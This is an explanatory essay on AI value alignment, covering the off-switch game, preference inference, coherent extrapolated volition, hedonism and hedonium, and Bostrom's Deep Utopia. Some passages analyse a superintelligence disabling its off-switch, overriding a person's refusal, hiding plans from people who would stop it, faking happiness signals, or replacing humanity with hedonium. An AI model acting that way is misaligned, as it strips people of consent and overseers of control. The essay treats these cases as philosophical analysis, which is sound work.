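The outcome also depends on how the machine expects people's error rate to vary with the stakes. In the table, the rate is the same whatever is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under their formula, someone who wrongly refuses a benefit of 10 in 20 per cent of cases would wrongly accept a loss of 20 in about 6 per cent. Asking is then worth about 7.08, so the machine asks after all. Their assumption is reasonable for everyday choices but harder to trust for permanent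 bliss, which nobody has tried and which a person could accept only once.

Engineers could make the machine less sure of its own judgment, but this would make it less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how a machine has less incentive to defer when it is too certain and knows the person is irrational, but asks too often to be of much use when it is too uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss of usefulness grows when the machine has more actions to choose from, and a superintelligence would have a great many.

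They also acknowledge that in their game the machine can learn about the person's preferences only from the person's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. A superintelligence that could predict people's answers from their writing or from brain scans would have such a source. It might still do what people want, but they would be relying on the accuracy of its estimate, since it would no longer need their permission.

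### Telling preferences from mistakes

The machine in the example needs to know how often people are wrong about what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it cannot learn this just by watching them.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's good sense, biases and confusion. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both. Suppose Anna refuses permanent bliss. She may dislike the idea and be choosing sensibly. She may long for bliss and be choosing as badly as possible. Or she may want nothing and refuse out of habit. Each account can be extended to fit everything else she does. They assume the machine already knows exactly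 what Anna would do in every situation, and the accounts still fit equally well, so more data about her behaviour will not help.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this kind of problem, doesn't help here because the simplest explanations are useless. Once a machine has a description of Anna's behaviour, it takes only a few more lines of code to add "and she wants to do exactly that". A realistic account would be longer, because it has to describe her aims, forgetfulness and biases. Reversing a realistic account, so that she wants the opposite of everything and always fails to get it, also adds very little length. The exact lengths depend on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann call these results semi-formal and claim them only for "reasonable" languages.

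They compare the problem to Hume's law. Facts about behaviour don't imply what a person wants unless the observer adds a "normative assumption" about how people's wants relate to their actions. This directly challenges Russell's third principle, because behaviour can't be the machine's only guide.

One reply is that researchers can supply the assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite researchers who inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning or giving too little weight to the future. This works if the researchers have picked the right biases. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to reduce the guesswork by having the machine learn the biases from data (*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, 2019). But this still requires some assumption, such as that people are close to rational, or that the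 researchers already know what people want in some of the training cases.

Irrationality can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone near a hole who can reach either of two rewards only by risking a fall. A rational person walks away whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals the preference. But the observer has to know that the person is an optimist, so this inference also depends on an assumption about how people choose.

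The best reply is that people infer one another's preferences every day. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree when they judge someone irrational, so they must already share many normative assumptions. Language models have learned from a great deal of human writing about regret, temptation and foolishness, and engineers could tell a machine to treat those judgements as evidence. That instruction would itself be a normative assumption, but a fairly modest one, and it would easily rule out the theory that Anna always tries to get what she hates.

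It would help less with her refusal of bliss, because people disagree about whether the refusal is a mistake. A consistent hedonist may well say it is, while someone who thinks achievement or friendship matters in itself will probably say Anna fully understood the offer. If engineers build either judgement into the machine's model of human error, they have largely decided in advance what it will learn from her answer.

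### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which predates assistance games, proposes a way to decide what counts as a mistake. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would do what he said, but he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would choose under better conditions his volition, and wants a superintelligence to work out the volition of humanity as a whole.

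The machine would begin with a detailed model of each person's mind. It would correct false beliefs, as in the case of the boxes, and give the simulated person more time and ability to think. It would also consider how people want to change. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve is a danger to others. His real reason is that he hates Steve, and he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. If Fred became more like the person he wishes to be, the plan would horrify him, so the machine would not count the killing as part of his volition. The machine would also model people developing together, because they change one another's minds.

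Yudkowsky suggests three measures of how far to trust the result. "Spread" is how unpredictable it is. "Muddle" is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain both about getting a banana and about not getting one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The machine then looks for wishes that people's volitions have in common. It considers how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

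Yudkowsky wanted the machine to need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. A machine that followed this rule would be slow to impose permanent bliss on people who cannot understand why they would come to want it. Whether they would come to want it depends on how the machine extrapolates them. But in the same essay, Yudkowsky doubted whether to build the rule in from the start, because it might make a poor first version of the procedure too hard to replace.

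Yudkowsky meant the procedure to be temporary. Its first task would be to find out what procedure, if any, people would want in its place. If they would not want a machine to extrapolate their wishes at all, it should shut itself down. If their wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop and call a programmer, or shut down safely. He regarded this as the main advantage over a fixed list of moral principles, which provides no way to correct the list if it is wrong.

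In an assistance game, the AI puts the question to Anna as she is, while in Yudkowsky's procedure it asks a simulated Anna who knows more. Using the simulation avoids holding her to her errors, but it gives her actual refusal less weight. Yudkowsky thought a person should not claim to act on a friend's volition once the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are too ready to interfere in others' lives for their supposed good. But he did not think the same rule settles what a superintelligence should do.

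The procedure also has Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Telling Fred which box holds the diamond clearly corrects him, but removing his hatred of Steve is a correction only because some of Fred's ideals count for more than his other impulses. Somebody has to tell the machine how to recognise those ideals. Yudkowsky admitted that different starting definitions might lead to different final results, and that some of the remaining problems might turn out to be impossible or badly posed.

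### Whether a machine could reason its way to the right goal

Russell and Yudkowsky both rely on engineers to give the machine its goal. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a machine with any complicated goal might come to respect people's goals through its own reasoning. He starts from a machine whose makers want it to maximise paperclips. They would need to specify whether staples count, whether a paperclip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether a paperclip counts if nobody could ever use it because the machine has turned all the people and paper into paperclips. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the machine has to learn what its goal is.

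According to an old argument, a machine cannot learn that one final goal is better than another, because it would need a standard for comparing them, and that standard would then be its real final goal. Petersen replies that people do learn about their final goals, by making vague ones more precise. When Ebenezer Scrooge gives up hoarding money for good cheer, for example, readers think he has discovered something. Even if he always wanted happiness, he still had to find out what it was. The standard in such cases is coherence, or fitting one's aims and beliefs together with as little conflict as possible.

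Petersen then argues that the machine must plan with its own future versions in mind, or they may undo its work. Software can be copied, split and merged, so the machine will find no sharp line between a future version of itself and a separate successor. If it expects its successors to carry on its goals, it should see that it is itself a successor to its designers. It would therefore ask why they wanted paperclips and conclude that they wanted useful ones. The designers' goals are mixed up with other people's in the same way, so the machine ends up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is close to ethical reasoning.

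The weakest step in Petersen's argument is from a machine sharing goals with its successors to it sharing goals with its makers. A machine has a practical reason to make its successors share its goals, because they will carry those goals out. It has no similar reason to adopt its makers' goals, just as people who know what evolution selected them for feel no duty to pursue it. Petersen could answer that people's goals are already fairly settled, whereas his machine is still working out what its goal means. Even then, the designers' intentions are only one of several things its goal could cohere with. He also excludes machines whose goals are simple enough to write down exactly, such as making as many objects as possible of one precise shape and alloy. He put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

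Four years later, Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, called this comfort "pretty cold" and turned to what engineers could do. He discusses one of Bostrom's suggestions, which is to give the machine the goal of realising whatever values its designers have written down and sealed in an envelope. The machine would not know what the values were, but it could guess that killing people would probably violate them, so it would have a reason to be careful while it found out.

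Petersen suggests rewarding the machine for many signs of happiness at once, with rules for balancing them. The signs might include smiles, laughter, people's own reports, contented sighs, brain scans and the absence of coercion. A machine that had to produce all of these might do best by working out what usually causes them. Using many signs would also make each one harder to fake on its own. But a superintelligence might fake them all together, and Petersen concedes that nobody knows the right mixture and that there might be no chance to correct a wrong one. He also describes a failure he calls "thinkful wishing", in which a machine that can revise its understanding of its goal drifts towards versions that are easier to satisfy, much as people decide they never wanted something they couldn't get.

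### Whether caring a little would be enough

Some people hope only that a superintelligence would care slightly about humans, even if it didn't exist to serve their preferences. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop RLHF, discussed this possibility online with Nate Soares in 2023. He argued that keeping people alive and letting them live as they choose would take a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources, so even very slight concern for them might be enough. People feel slight concern for many weaker creatures, and he thought it plausible that AI systems would too, though he still regarded an AI takeover as a catastrophe.

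Serving people's preferences could take few resources. Less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, so a machine that set aside for people a billionth of the output of a star like the Sun would give them more energy than the Earth now receives.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, published on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that an AI would pick up preferences just because the ideas appear in its training data. For the sake of argument, though, they suppose it acquires a weak preference for "free people getting what they want" among millions of others, and ask what the AI would do with that preference.

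A superintelligence might grant every wish, within an energy budget, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. If it kept people apart to prevent that, many might still ruin their own lives with careless wishes. It could satisfy the desire for revenge as readily as the desire for love, or hold people forever to the values of the 2020s. It could decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them because they are so numerous. Or it could copy everyone's brain into a computer and leave the copies alone, until the first to master the system made themselves permanent dictators. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and expect the real outcome to be stranger.

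They also argue that an AI's other preferences would distort its concern for people. Many humans want to preserve nature, but with enough power they would probably remove the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise change them in some ways first.

The list shows that a phrase such as "free people getting what they want" can mean many things, but not how likely each meaning is. An AI that cared slightly about what people actually mean would know enough to reject most of these readings. Christiano's hope therefore depends more on whether the AI cares about the right thing than on how much it cares. That keeping people alive would take few resources is not evidence about what the AI would care about.

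The off-switch game also doesn't protect people from a machine that cares about them only slightly, because its protection requires the machine to have no other objective. In the example with perfect answers, asking improves the person's expected result by 2. Suppose the machine gives that person's interests one-thousandth of the weight it gives to a project of its own. Asking is then worth 0.002 to the machine, so it will act without asking if the delay reduces the project's value by 0.01.

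Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless concede much to Russell's side. They accept that nobody needs to list every human desire and give it a weight, because engineers could in principle give an AI a goal that refers to human beings and to what they are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser and knew more. They think humanity could one day solve this problem, though they consider it more urgent to build an AI that lets people correct it when they discover a mistake. They object to attempting any of this with present methods, in which developers train enormous systems they don't understand while racing competitors. Russell's mathematics doesn't answer that objection, because an assistance game begins with a machine that already has the right goal.

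## The view that lasting pleasure would be the right outcome

Russell and Yudkowsky would both call it a failure if a superintelligence put Anna into permanent bliss after she had refused it. A consistent hedonist might call it a success, because by hedonist standards she is better off than her own choice would have left her.

The theory behind this conclusion is hedonistic utilitarianism, which holds that people ought to bring about the greatest possible balance of pleasure over pain, counting everyone who can feel either. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend the version held by the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Singer had for many years been a well-known defender of preference utilitarianism, which holds that people ought to satisfy preferences instead.

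### The case for hedonism

De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that not all reasons for action come from desires. If they did, someone who cared nothing for distant strangers or future generations would have no reason to avoid harming them, and De Lazari-Radek and Singer think everyone has such reasons, whatever their desires. Bart Schultz's review of their book describes an example they borrow from Parfit, an otherwise normal man who doesn't mind any agony he will feel on a future Tuesday, though he knows it will hurt as much as agony on a Monday. Someone who thinks all reasons start from a person's present desires can't explain what is wrong with his attitude.

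If reason can correct what people want, what is good for them may be what they would want if they thought rationally. Following Sidgwick, de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that it is rational to want only desirable states of mind for their own sake. On this view, freedom, knowledge and friendship matter because of how they affect people's experience. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude only that if no theory based on desire works, hedonism is the most plausible alternative.

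De Lazari-Radek and Singer also describe hedonism as an objective list with one item. But if people can have reason to seek things they don't want, a defender of a longer list can claim that they have reason to seek knowledge and friendship too. De Lazari-Radek and Singer distrust many of the intuitions behind such claims, because evolution and upbringing can produce convictions that are useful but false. The belief that pleasure is good could be doubted on the same grounds, since natural selection would have made animals seek pleasure whether or not it was good.

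Sinhababu answers this in *The epistemic argument for hedonism* by arguing that people know the goodness of pleasure directly. He starts from how often people have been wrong about morality. Near the end of the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and Homer treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. When two people contradict each other about a moral fact, at least one of them is mistaken. Widespread disagreement therefore means widespread error, so the usual ways of forming moral beliefs must be unreliable. Sinhababu would give up every moral belief that doesn't come from an unusually reliable source.

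He thinks one source, introspection, qualifies. Someone looking at a lemon can attend to the experience and notice that it is bright, and someone enjoying a meal can likewise notice that the experience is good. Natural selection favoured accurate introspection, because creatures that couldn't tell what they were experiencing would have formed useless beliefs about their surroundings. He thinks people who believe sexual pleasure is bad are responding to disgust or guilt. He also argues that other people's pleasure must be good, since the same experience has the same qualities whoever has it. He admits that these arguments won't make hedonism feel right, just as an optical illusion looks the same to people who know the truth.

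The step from how pleasure feels to what anyone ought to do is doubtful. People can agree that yellow looks bright without concluding that there ought to be more brightness. Sinhababu replies that people recognise good things through hope and delight, which are themselves pleasant, and that these feelings accurately represent whatever shares their pleasant character. He only sketches this theory, and a critic who rejects it will think Hume's law still blocks the inference.

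Introspection also can't show that pleasure is the only good, because it reveals nothing about the value of things outside experience. Sinhababu accepts this, and concludes that people should doubt that other goods exist, not deny it. A superintelligence that shared this doubt would have reason to hesitate before permanently destroying things that might be good in themselves, but if it denied that they were good, it would have no reason to preserve them for their own sake.

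### What the machine would have to do

The philosopher Brad Hooker argued, against de Lazari-Radek and Singer, that it isn't immoral to choose the sorbet you like least. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, reply that it is, though only very slightly, because the choice creates less pleasure and benefits nobody else. They know that many readers will find this absurd. But if choosing a sorbet can be wrong because it gives the chooser less pleasure, then refusing permanent bliss can be wrong too, and a machine that overrode the refusal might be doing what it ought to do.

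De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend what Sidgwick called esoteric morality, the idea that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do or recommend openly. They apply it to charity, where publicly asking for less may raise more money. A superintelligence with the same principles would have a reason to hide its plans from people who would try to stop it.

The builders of a machine meant to maximise pleasure would need to define pleasure, and Singer and de Lazari-Radek concede that the definition needs more work. If pleasure is one particular feeling, as sweetness is one particular taste, defenders of the theory have to explain why this feeling alone is good, and some people may not want it. If pleasure is instead any feeling that people want for the way it feels, the theory again depends on what people want. Singer and de Lazari-Radek are also unsure how to answer the philosopher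 Adam Shriver, who argues from neuroscience that pleasure and pain aren't opposite ends of one scale. If he is right, a machine told to maximise pleasure minus pain would need a rule for weighing one against the other, and nobody has supplied one.

### Varied well-being and uniform bliss

People who favour lasting pleasure want different things. The British philosopher David Pearce wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering and make life permanently pleasant, with some moments still better than others. A simpler proposal is to raise everyone to the greatest pleasure they can feel and hold them there. The most radical proposal is to replace people with hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible.

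People tend to drift back to a personal average mood, or "hedonic set-point", after good and bad events, and Pearce proposes raising that average. Suppose that losing a chess game is worth −5 to Ben, an ordinary afternoon is worth 0 and a visit from an old friend is worth +5. If engineers raise all his moods by 20 points, the three are worth 15, 20 and 25. Ben no longer suffers, but he still prefers the visit to the ordinary afternoon by 5 points, so he still has a reason to phone his friend. If they instead fix every experience at 25, he gains nothing by phoning.

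Raising the average would still change some of Ben's choices. If an ordinary day were worth 20 instead of 0, he would lose much more by dying early, so he might give up mountaineering.

Defenders of this proposal reject the label "wireheading" because an electrode produces pleasure regardless of its owner's surroundings, whereas Ben's pleasure would still carry information about his life. They are partly right, since his friend causes the difference between 20 and 25, but no event in his life causes the 20. However, nobody calls people born with a cheerful temperament wireheads, even though events in their lives don't cause their baseline pleasure either.

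*Wireheading Done Right*, a 2016 essay on the website Qualia Computing, keeps the term "wireheading" but gives it a different meaning. It distinguishes three kinds of euphoria: "fast" euphoria from stimulants, exercise or anticipation; "slow" euphoria from opioids, massage or a hug; and "spiritual" euphoria from philosophy, religious practice or psychedelics. Drugs are a poor source of lasting pleasure because their effect weakens with use and withdrawal brings on the opposite mood. Brain electrodes seem to avoid both problems, but some people who have them neglect everything else.

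The essay's remedy is to rewire the brain so that each kind of euphoria temporarily dulls itself and makes another kind easier to reach. Its two imaginary wireheads, Leona and Link, are full of energy in the morning, wildly creative in the afternoon and deeply relaxed at night. They enjoy every state without feeling compelled to stay in it, and they keep learning.

Nobody has built such a brain. The essay draws on mood records from hundreds of thousands of users of a social network, who chose from 176 words to describe how they felt. These records are evidence of how ordinary moods follow one another, but they don't show that a person could live without the bad ones. Much of the argument for variety is economic. The essay warns of "pure replicators", minds that don't care how anything feels and use all their resources to survive and multiply. Happy minds would have to stay curious and useful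 to compete with them. A superintelligence that did all the work and kept such rivals in check would remove that reason for variety. A hedonist would then have to count Ben's ups and downs as a loss, since he could have 25 all the time.

Pearce can resist this because, as a negative utilitarian, he gives priority to preventing suffering and doesn't aim for maximum pleasure. On his website, HedWeb, he writes that negative utilitarians can accept wildly different futures as long as nobody creates more experience below "hedonic zero", the point where experience becomes unpleasant. A classical utilitarian also values extra pleasure, and so has no such reason to stop short of the maximum. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) adds that a utilitarian can't ignore the conversion of the universe into pleasure just because it is far in the future, since pleasure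 counts the same whenever it occurs. The expansion of the universe would probably limit how far the conversion could spread.

### How pleasure comes apart from happy lives

According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium*, Carl Shulman introduced the word "hedonium" in a 2012 essay on whether pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient. He also defined "dolorium" as matter arranged to produce as much pain as possible.

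In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes what an AI with hedonism as its final goal would build. It would first turn matter into the best possible computers and use them to run digital minds in states of euphoria. It would then try to reduce the computation each mind requires. A mind may not need memory, perception, language or planning to feel pleasure, so the AI might simulate only the reward circuitry. It might also leave out the fine detail of nerve cells, replace repeated calculations with stored answers, and let many minds share most of their machinery.

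If simulating only the reward circuitry takes one-hundredth of the computing that a whole mind takes, and a coarser simulation takes one-tenth of that, the AI gets 1,000 times as much pleasure from the same hardware. It would keep memory or language only if they added more pleasure than it could get by using the same computing to run more reward circuitry. This assumes that the stripped-down minds feel as much pleasure as complete ones.

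Pleasure now occurs only in creatures that live through time, so the way to get more of it is to improve their lives or to have more of them. That makes it reasonable, for now, to picture a universe full of pleasure as one full of happy people, as those who like the idea often do. With Bostrom's technology, a machine could produce pleasure without producing happy lives. Consider a violinist whose best moment is the applause after a concert she spent twenty years preparing for. A machine whose goal was happy lives would have to simulate the twenty years, but one whose goal was pleasure could instead run ten seconds of applause about 63 million times. It would also have little reason to give her company, since simulating a thousand people who all know one another means keeping track of 499,500 relationships, which it could avoid by keeping each mind solitary.

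One reply is that perhaps only a being with memories, beliefs and plans can feel anything, so the most efficient source of pleasure would closely resemble a person. This might be true, but the value of those lives would then depend on whether feeling pleasure requires them. Someone who would object to the looped applause even if it were pleasant already values something other than pleasure. A hedonist could count pleasure only when it belongs to a life, but would then have to explain what the life adds, and that explanation might exclude the pleasures of simpler animals.

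A hedonist's remaining option is to accept the loop, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer's discussion of population suggests a defense. They cite the psychologist Joshua Greene's point that human intuition hardly responds to the difference between 100 million and 10 billion, so revulsion at an astronomical number of tiny pleasures may be unreliable. But the looped violinist is one person, so difficulty grasping large numbers can't explain away people's revulsion at her case.

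### Bliss without consent

Many people will think that the machine wrongs Anna even if she enjoys every minute, because the life is hers and she said no. A hedonist can explain this conviction without sharing it. People who overrule someone for that person's own good are often mistaken or self-serving, and the person overruled resents it, so a strict rule against doing so makes society happier. Singer and de Lazari-Radek similarly suggest that people may be happier if nobody criticises their choices in some areas of life.

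This explanation works well for human meddlers, but it gives Anna much less protection from a superintelligence that can accurately predict what she would enjoy and can remove her resentment along with her other discomforts. The hedonist then has to say that her refusal no longer matters. Anyone who has heard the explanation and still thinks her refusal matters has a reason to reject hedonism as a complete guide to how a machine should treat people.

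Pearce's version can largely avoid the problem, because people could choose it for themselves and begin with a small change. He thinks most preference utilitarians would accept even a large rise in people's moods if it came about "safely, intelligently and conservatively", which he calls a big "if". Children whose parents chose the change for them wouldn't have consented to it, but children don't consent to the temperaments they inherit today either.

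Hedonium allows no such gradual choice, so its defenders need another kind of compromise. Häggström (2014) quotes Bostrom's suggestion for one in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. Simulating human brains isn't the most efficient way to make pleasure, so a machine that maximised pleasure would probably kill everyone. But people could let it convert almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium and keep the Milky Way for themselves. A hundred billion other galaxies would still produce pleasure, so only a tiny fraction of the total would be lost.

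Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects that the fraction is irrelevant. The decision affects only the Milky Way, where it might mean 10^24 thriving beings instead of 10^45 even happier ones. He argues that by hedonistic standards this would be far worse than any crime in history, and that pleasure elsewhere would not excuse it, just as the survival of seven billion other people does not excuse a murder. He shares Bostrom's preference for keeping the galaxy, but doubts that this preference is consistent with giving morality great weight.

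Häggström is right if hedonistic utilitarianism is certainly true. Bostrom's proposal makes better sense as a bargain between people who disagree, or between the theories an undecided person finds plausible. HedWeb considers such a bargain, in which a vast amount of hedonium surrounds a region where sentient agents live. Each side gets most of what it wants, but only because neither has the power or the confidence to take everything, whereas a superintelligence certain of hedonism would have both.

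### Which systems feel anything

A machine could also convert a galaxy into computers that feel nothing, which even a hedonist would regard as a total loss. Pearce thinks digital hedonium would feel nothing. He holds that conscious experiences are concrete physical states of the brain, and that a digital computer can't bind its many separate operations into a single experience. Many philosophers and scientists disagree with him, and no accepted test would settle the matter.

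Singer and de Lazari-Radek treat who can feel pleasure as an empirical question. They cite the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness (2012), in which neuroscientists concluded that mammals, birds and some other animals, including octopuses, have the brain structures that generate consciousness. Researchers reach such conclusions by comparing an animal's anatomy, physiology and behaviour with those of humans. Hedonium has no nerves and no behaviour, so researchers could not use this method to tell whether it feels pleasure.

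Reward circuitry may be a poor guide too. In commentary attached to Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2010), Qualia Computing points to findings that pleasure and reinforcement can occur separately in the brain. A machine that copied the reinforcement circuits might therefore leave out the pleasure.

Doubt about whether hedonium feels anything wouldn't necessarily stop a maximiser from replacing people with it. If hedonium does feel, it might produce 1,000 times as much pleasure as people do with the same resources. A machine that accepts this figure and sees a 1 per cent chance that hedonium feels would expect ten times as much pleasure from hedonium as from people. It would keep the people only if it put the chance below one in a thousand. The better hedonist reply is that the machine should wait. The universe will last a very long time, so a few centuries of research would sacrifice relatively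 little pleasure and might prevent an irreversible mistake. Until then, brains are the safest place to produce pleasure, which is a reason for a hedonist to prefer Pearce's programme.

Mistakes about existing people could be just as serious. Häggström imagines a machine that concludes that every possible sentient being suffers more than it enjoys. The best total of pleasure minus suffering it could then achieve is zero, by exterminating everyone. Most people say they are fairly happy, but he asks whether evolution might have deceived them. The machine would have to decide whether to believe them.

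### Whether anyone would be left to benefit

The machine in the opening case was supposed to make people happy. If it replaces them with hedonium, it creates a great deal of pleasure, but those people don't feel any of it. Ben's case, in which he lives in uniform bliss, is less clear. He might still have his memories but never use them, and his friends could reasonably wonder whether he was still there in any sense that mattered.

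Hedonism doesn't by itself require the replacement. It is a theory of what is good for someone, and a hedonist could hold that only those who already exist, or will exist anyway, have a claim to be made happy. That hedonist would want pleasure for Ben and would see no gain in killing him to make room for something more efficient. Hedonium follows when hedonism is combined with the view that total pleasure matters, whoever has it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer lean towards that view. They argue that, from an impartial standpoint, a person's own good matters no more than anyone else's similar good, and Schultz reports that they accept, rather meekly, Sidgwick's aim of maximising the total.

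The Qualia Computing commentary offers a more radical reply. If everyone is really one consciousness, dying is more like forgetting something than ceasing to exist, and Ben isn't lost when the machine replaces him. Few people believe this, and it would be reckless for a machine to kill everyone because of it.

Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* describes bliss that a person would still be there to experience. An imagined future self writes to a present-day human from a life of pleasure beyond human understanding. The writer has lived for ages and read all the human authors, and promises that the change from human life to this one can be as gradual as growing up. The writer asks for three transformations: longer life, greater minds and deeper well-being. A strict hedonist would want the first two only for the sake of the third, but the writer calls mind an end as well as a means.

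## The view that pleasure is one layer of a good life

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what people would do all day in a future as fortunate as the one his letter describes. He supposes that they have built superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth it brings. Machines do all the necessary work, and people can change their own bodies, moods and abilities at will. Nobody forces bliss on Anna, but anyone who wants permanent pleasure can have it. Bostrom counts pleasure as the first of five layers of a good life.

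In *The path to utopia*, a 2024 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, he said that the book leaves three problems aside: making machines do what people want, stopping people from misusing them, and treating digital minds properly. He thinks people should spend most of their time on those problems. But somebody may eventually have to decide what a successful future should contain, and he hopes the book will help them prepare.

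Matthew Hammerton, a philosopher at Singapore Management University, explains in his *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) that Bostrom compares his extreme cases to a particle accelerator that separates values into their components. In ordinary life these components occur together. A father who teaches his daughter to read is useful to her, enjoys the lessons and grows closer to her, so he rarely has to ask which of these he values.

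### How human effort loses its point

Human effort could become unnecessary to two degrees. In what Bostrom calls "shallow redundancy", machines do paid work better and more cheaply than people. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that growth would leave people with almost no need to work. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that working hours have fallen by perhaps a quarter, because people have taken most of the gain as extra consumption. Some of that spending is a contest nobody can win for good, since two billionaires can't both own the longest yacht. If machines did almost every job better, people might still want more money, but few could earn any. The exceptions would be jobs that customers want a human to do, and Bostrom's examples in Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, are priests, prostitutes and politicians.

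Bostrom regards the loss of paid work as a fairly superficial problem. Peter McCluskey's *Book review* mentions Bostrom's comparison with children and retired people, whom nobody considers failures for not having a job. Bostrom thinks a good culture of leisure could teach everyone else to live well without a job, through the arts, sport, nature and conversation.

"Deep redundancy" takes away the practical point of leisure too. Tiny robots could keep people fit while they sleep, so nobody would need to exercise. A machine could teach someone Portuguese by reading the connections in her brain, working out what they encode, calculating which changes would add the language without damaging anything else, and making those changes overnight. Even parenting could become redundant. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* describes an AI nanny that is better than any parent and even has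 the right flaws. Each hour that parents spent looking after the child themselves would do the child some harm.

If minds are fully malleable, a machine can also supply the enjoyment of running or gardening, so people wouldn't need to do either to get it. Someone who runs for her health and the good mood afterwards could have both without getting out of bed, and her only remaining reason to run would be that she values running itself. Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts in shape, and wonders whether people without such needs would turn into "contented pleasure blobs".

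### The five layers

The Independent reports that Bostrom calls his answers to this threat "five rings of defence".

Pleasure is the first layer, and it addresses the fear that life without work would be miserable. Bostrom sets aside the removal of present suffering, which he thinks might be reason enough to want such a world. He asks readers not to sneer at engineered pleasure. As Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, people judge it by drugs and pornography, which are shabby approximations. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that raw pleasure is intellectually uninteresting but "might ultimately be the most important single thing", and that its critics might easily change their minds if they tried it. People can be wrong about an experience they have never had, but a critic's change of mind wouldn't by itself show whether she had learned something or the pleasure had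 impaired her judgement.

Bostrom includes more than pleasure because a life of pleasure alone is still open to the complaint that nothing else is going on in it. He gives the example of an addict with a wonderful drug, lying on a flea-infested mattress in a dark room. In a world this rich, people could add other things to their lives without giving up much pleasure.

The second layer, which Bostrom calls "experience texture", attaches the pleasure to something worth attending to, such as beauty, truth or goodness. In Alexander's illustration, someone walks through the woods at sunrise feeling the joy of a first child's birth together with Einstein's excitement at his first glimpse of relativity. Traditional ideas of heaven, in which people contemplate God and feel love as a result, have the same two layers. Adding the second layer answers the complaint that bliss is mindless, but not the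 complaint that the person is only a spectator.

A very long life might also use up everything interesting. Bostrom is unsure whether that would happen, but suggests that people could learn to notice ever finer differences between works of art. Calum Chace, in another review, describes a case that this kind of adjustment can't fix. Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, has rewired his brain so that carving chair legs thrills him, even after hundreds of thousands of them. His life is boring even though he doesn't feel bored. Technology could abolish the feeling of boredom without making life any more interesting, so a guarantee of never feeling bored isn't enough for readers who think an interesting life matters in itself.

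The third layer is activity done for its own sake, which Bostrom calls "autotelic". Daniel Smith, writing in *The Times of Israel*, mentions building sandcastles, watching birds and witty conversation. Bostrom's best example is a cup of tea. Someone might learn all she can from Shakespeare in a few decades of study, but her 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, may be as good as one she drank a century earlier. She is now doing something, which answers the complaint about spectators, but nothing is at stake and she can hardly fail.

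Artificial purpose, the fourth layer, brings back effort and the risk of failure. Golfers set themselves the goal of getting a ball into 18 holes, and the goal itself rules out carrying the ball there by hand, even though that would be quicker. People in a solved world could likewise adopt goals that forbid help from machines. Mountaineers already do something similar, and still see a point in climbing Everest even though a helicopter might take them up. Such goals are still open to the complaint that they are arbitrary, because nobody needs the ball to be in the hole.

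The fifth layer consists of purposes that come from other people and from traditions. Suppose Ben wants his old friend to have the birthday dinner she wants, and she wants him to cook it himself. A machine could cook a better dinner, but it wouldn't be the one she wants. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for Clearer Thinking, gives the example of a wedding speech, which would disappoint the couple if the speaker had left it all to an AI, however good it was. Similarly, robots could perform a community's rituals perfectly, but the community might not count that as keeping the tradition alive.

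Ben's purpose is real in a way that the golfer's isn't, because somebody else wants what only he can provide. But his contribution is still small, and someone who wanted to cure a disease or end a famine would find none left.

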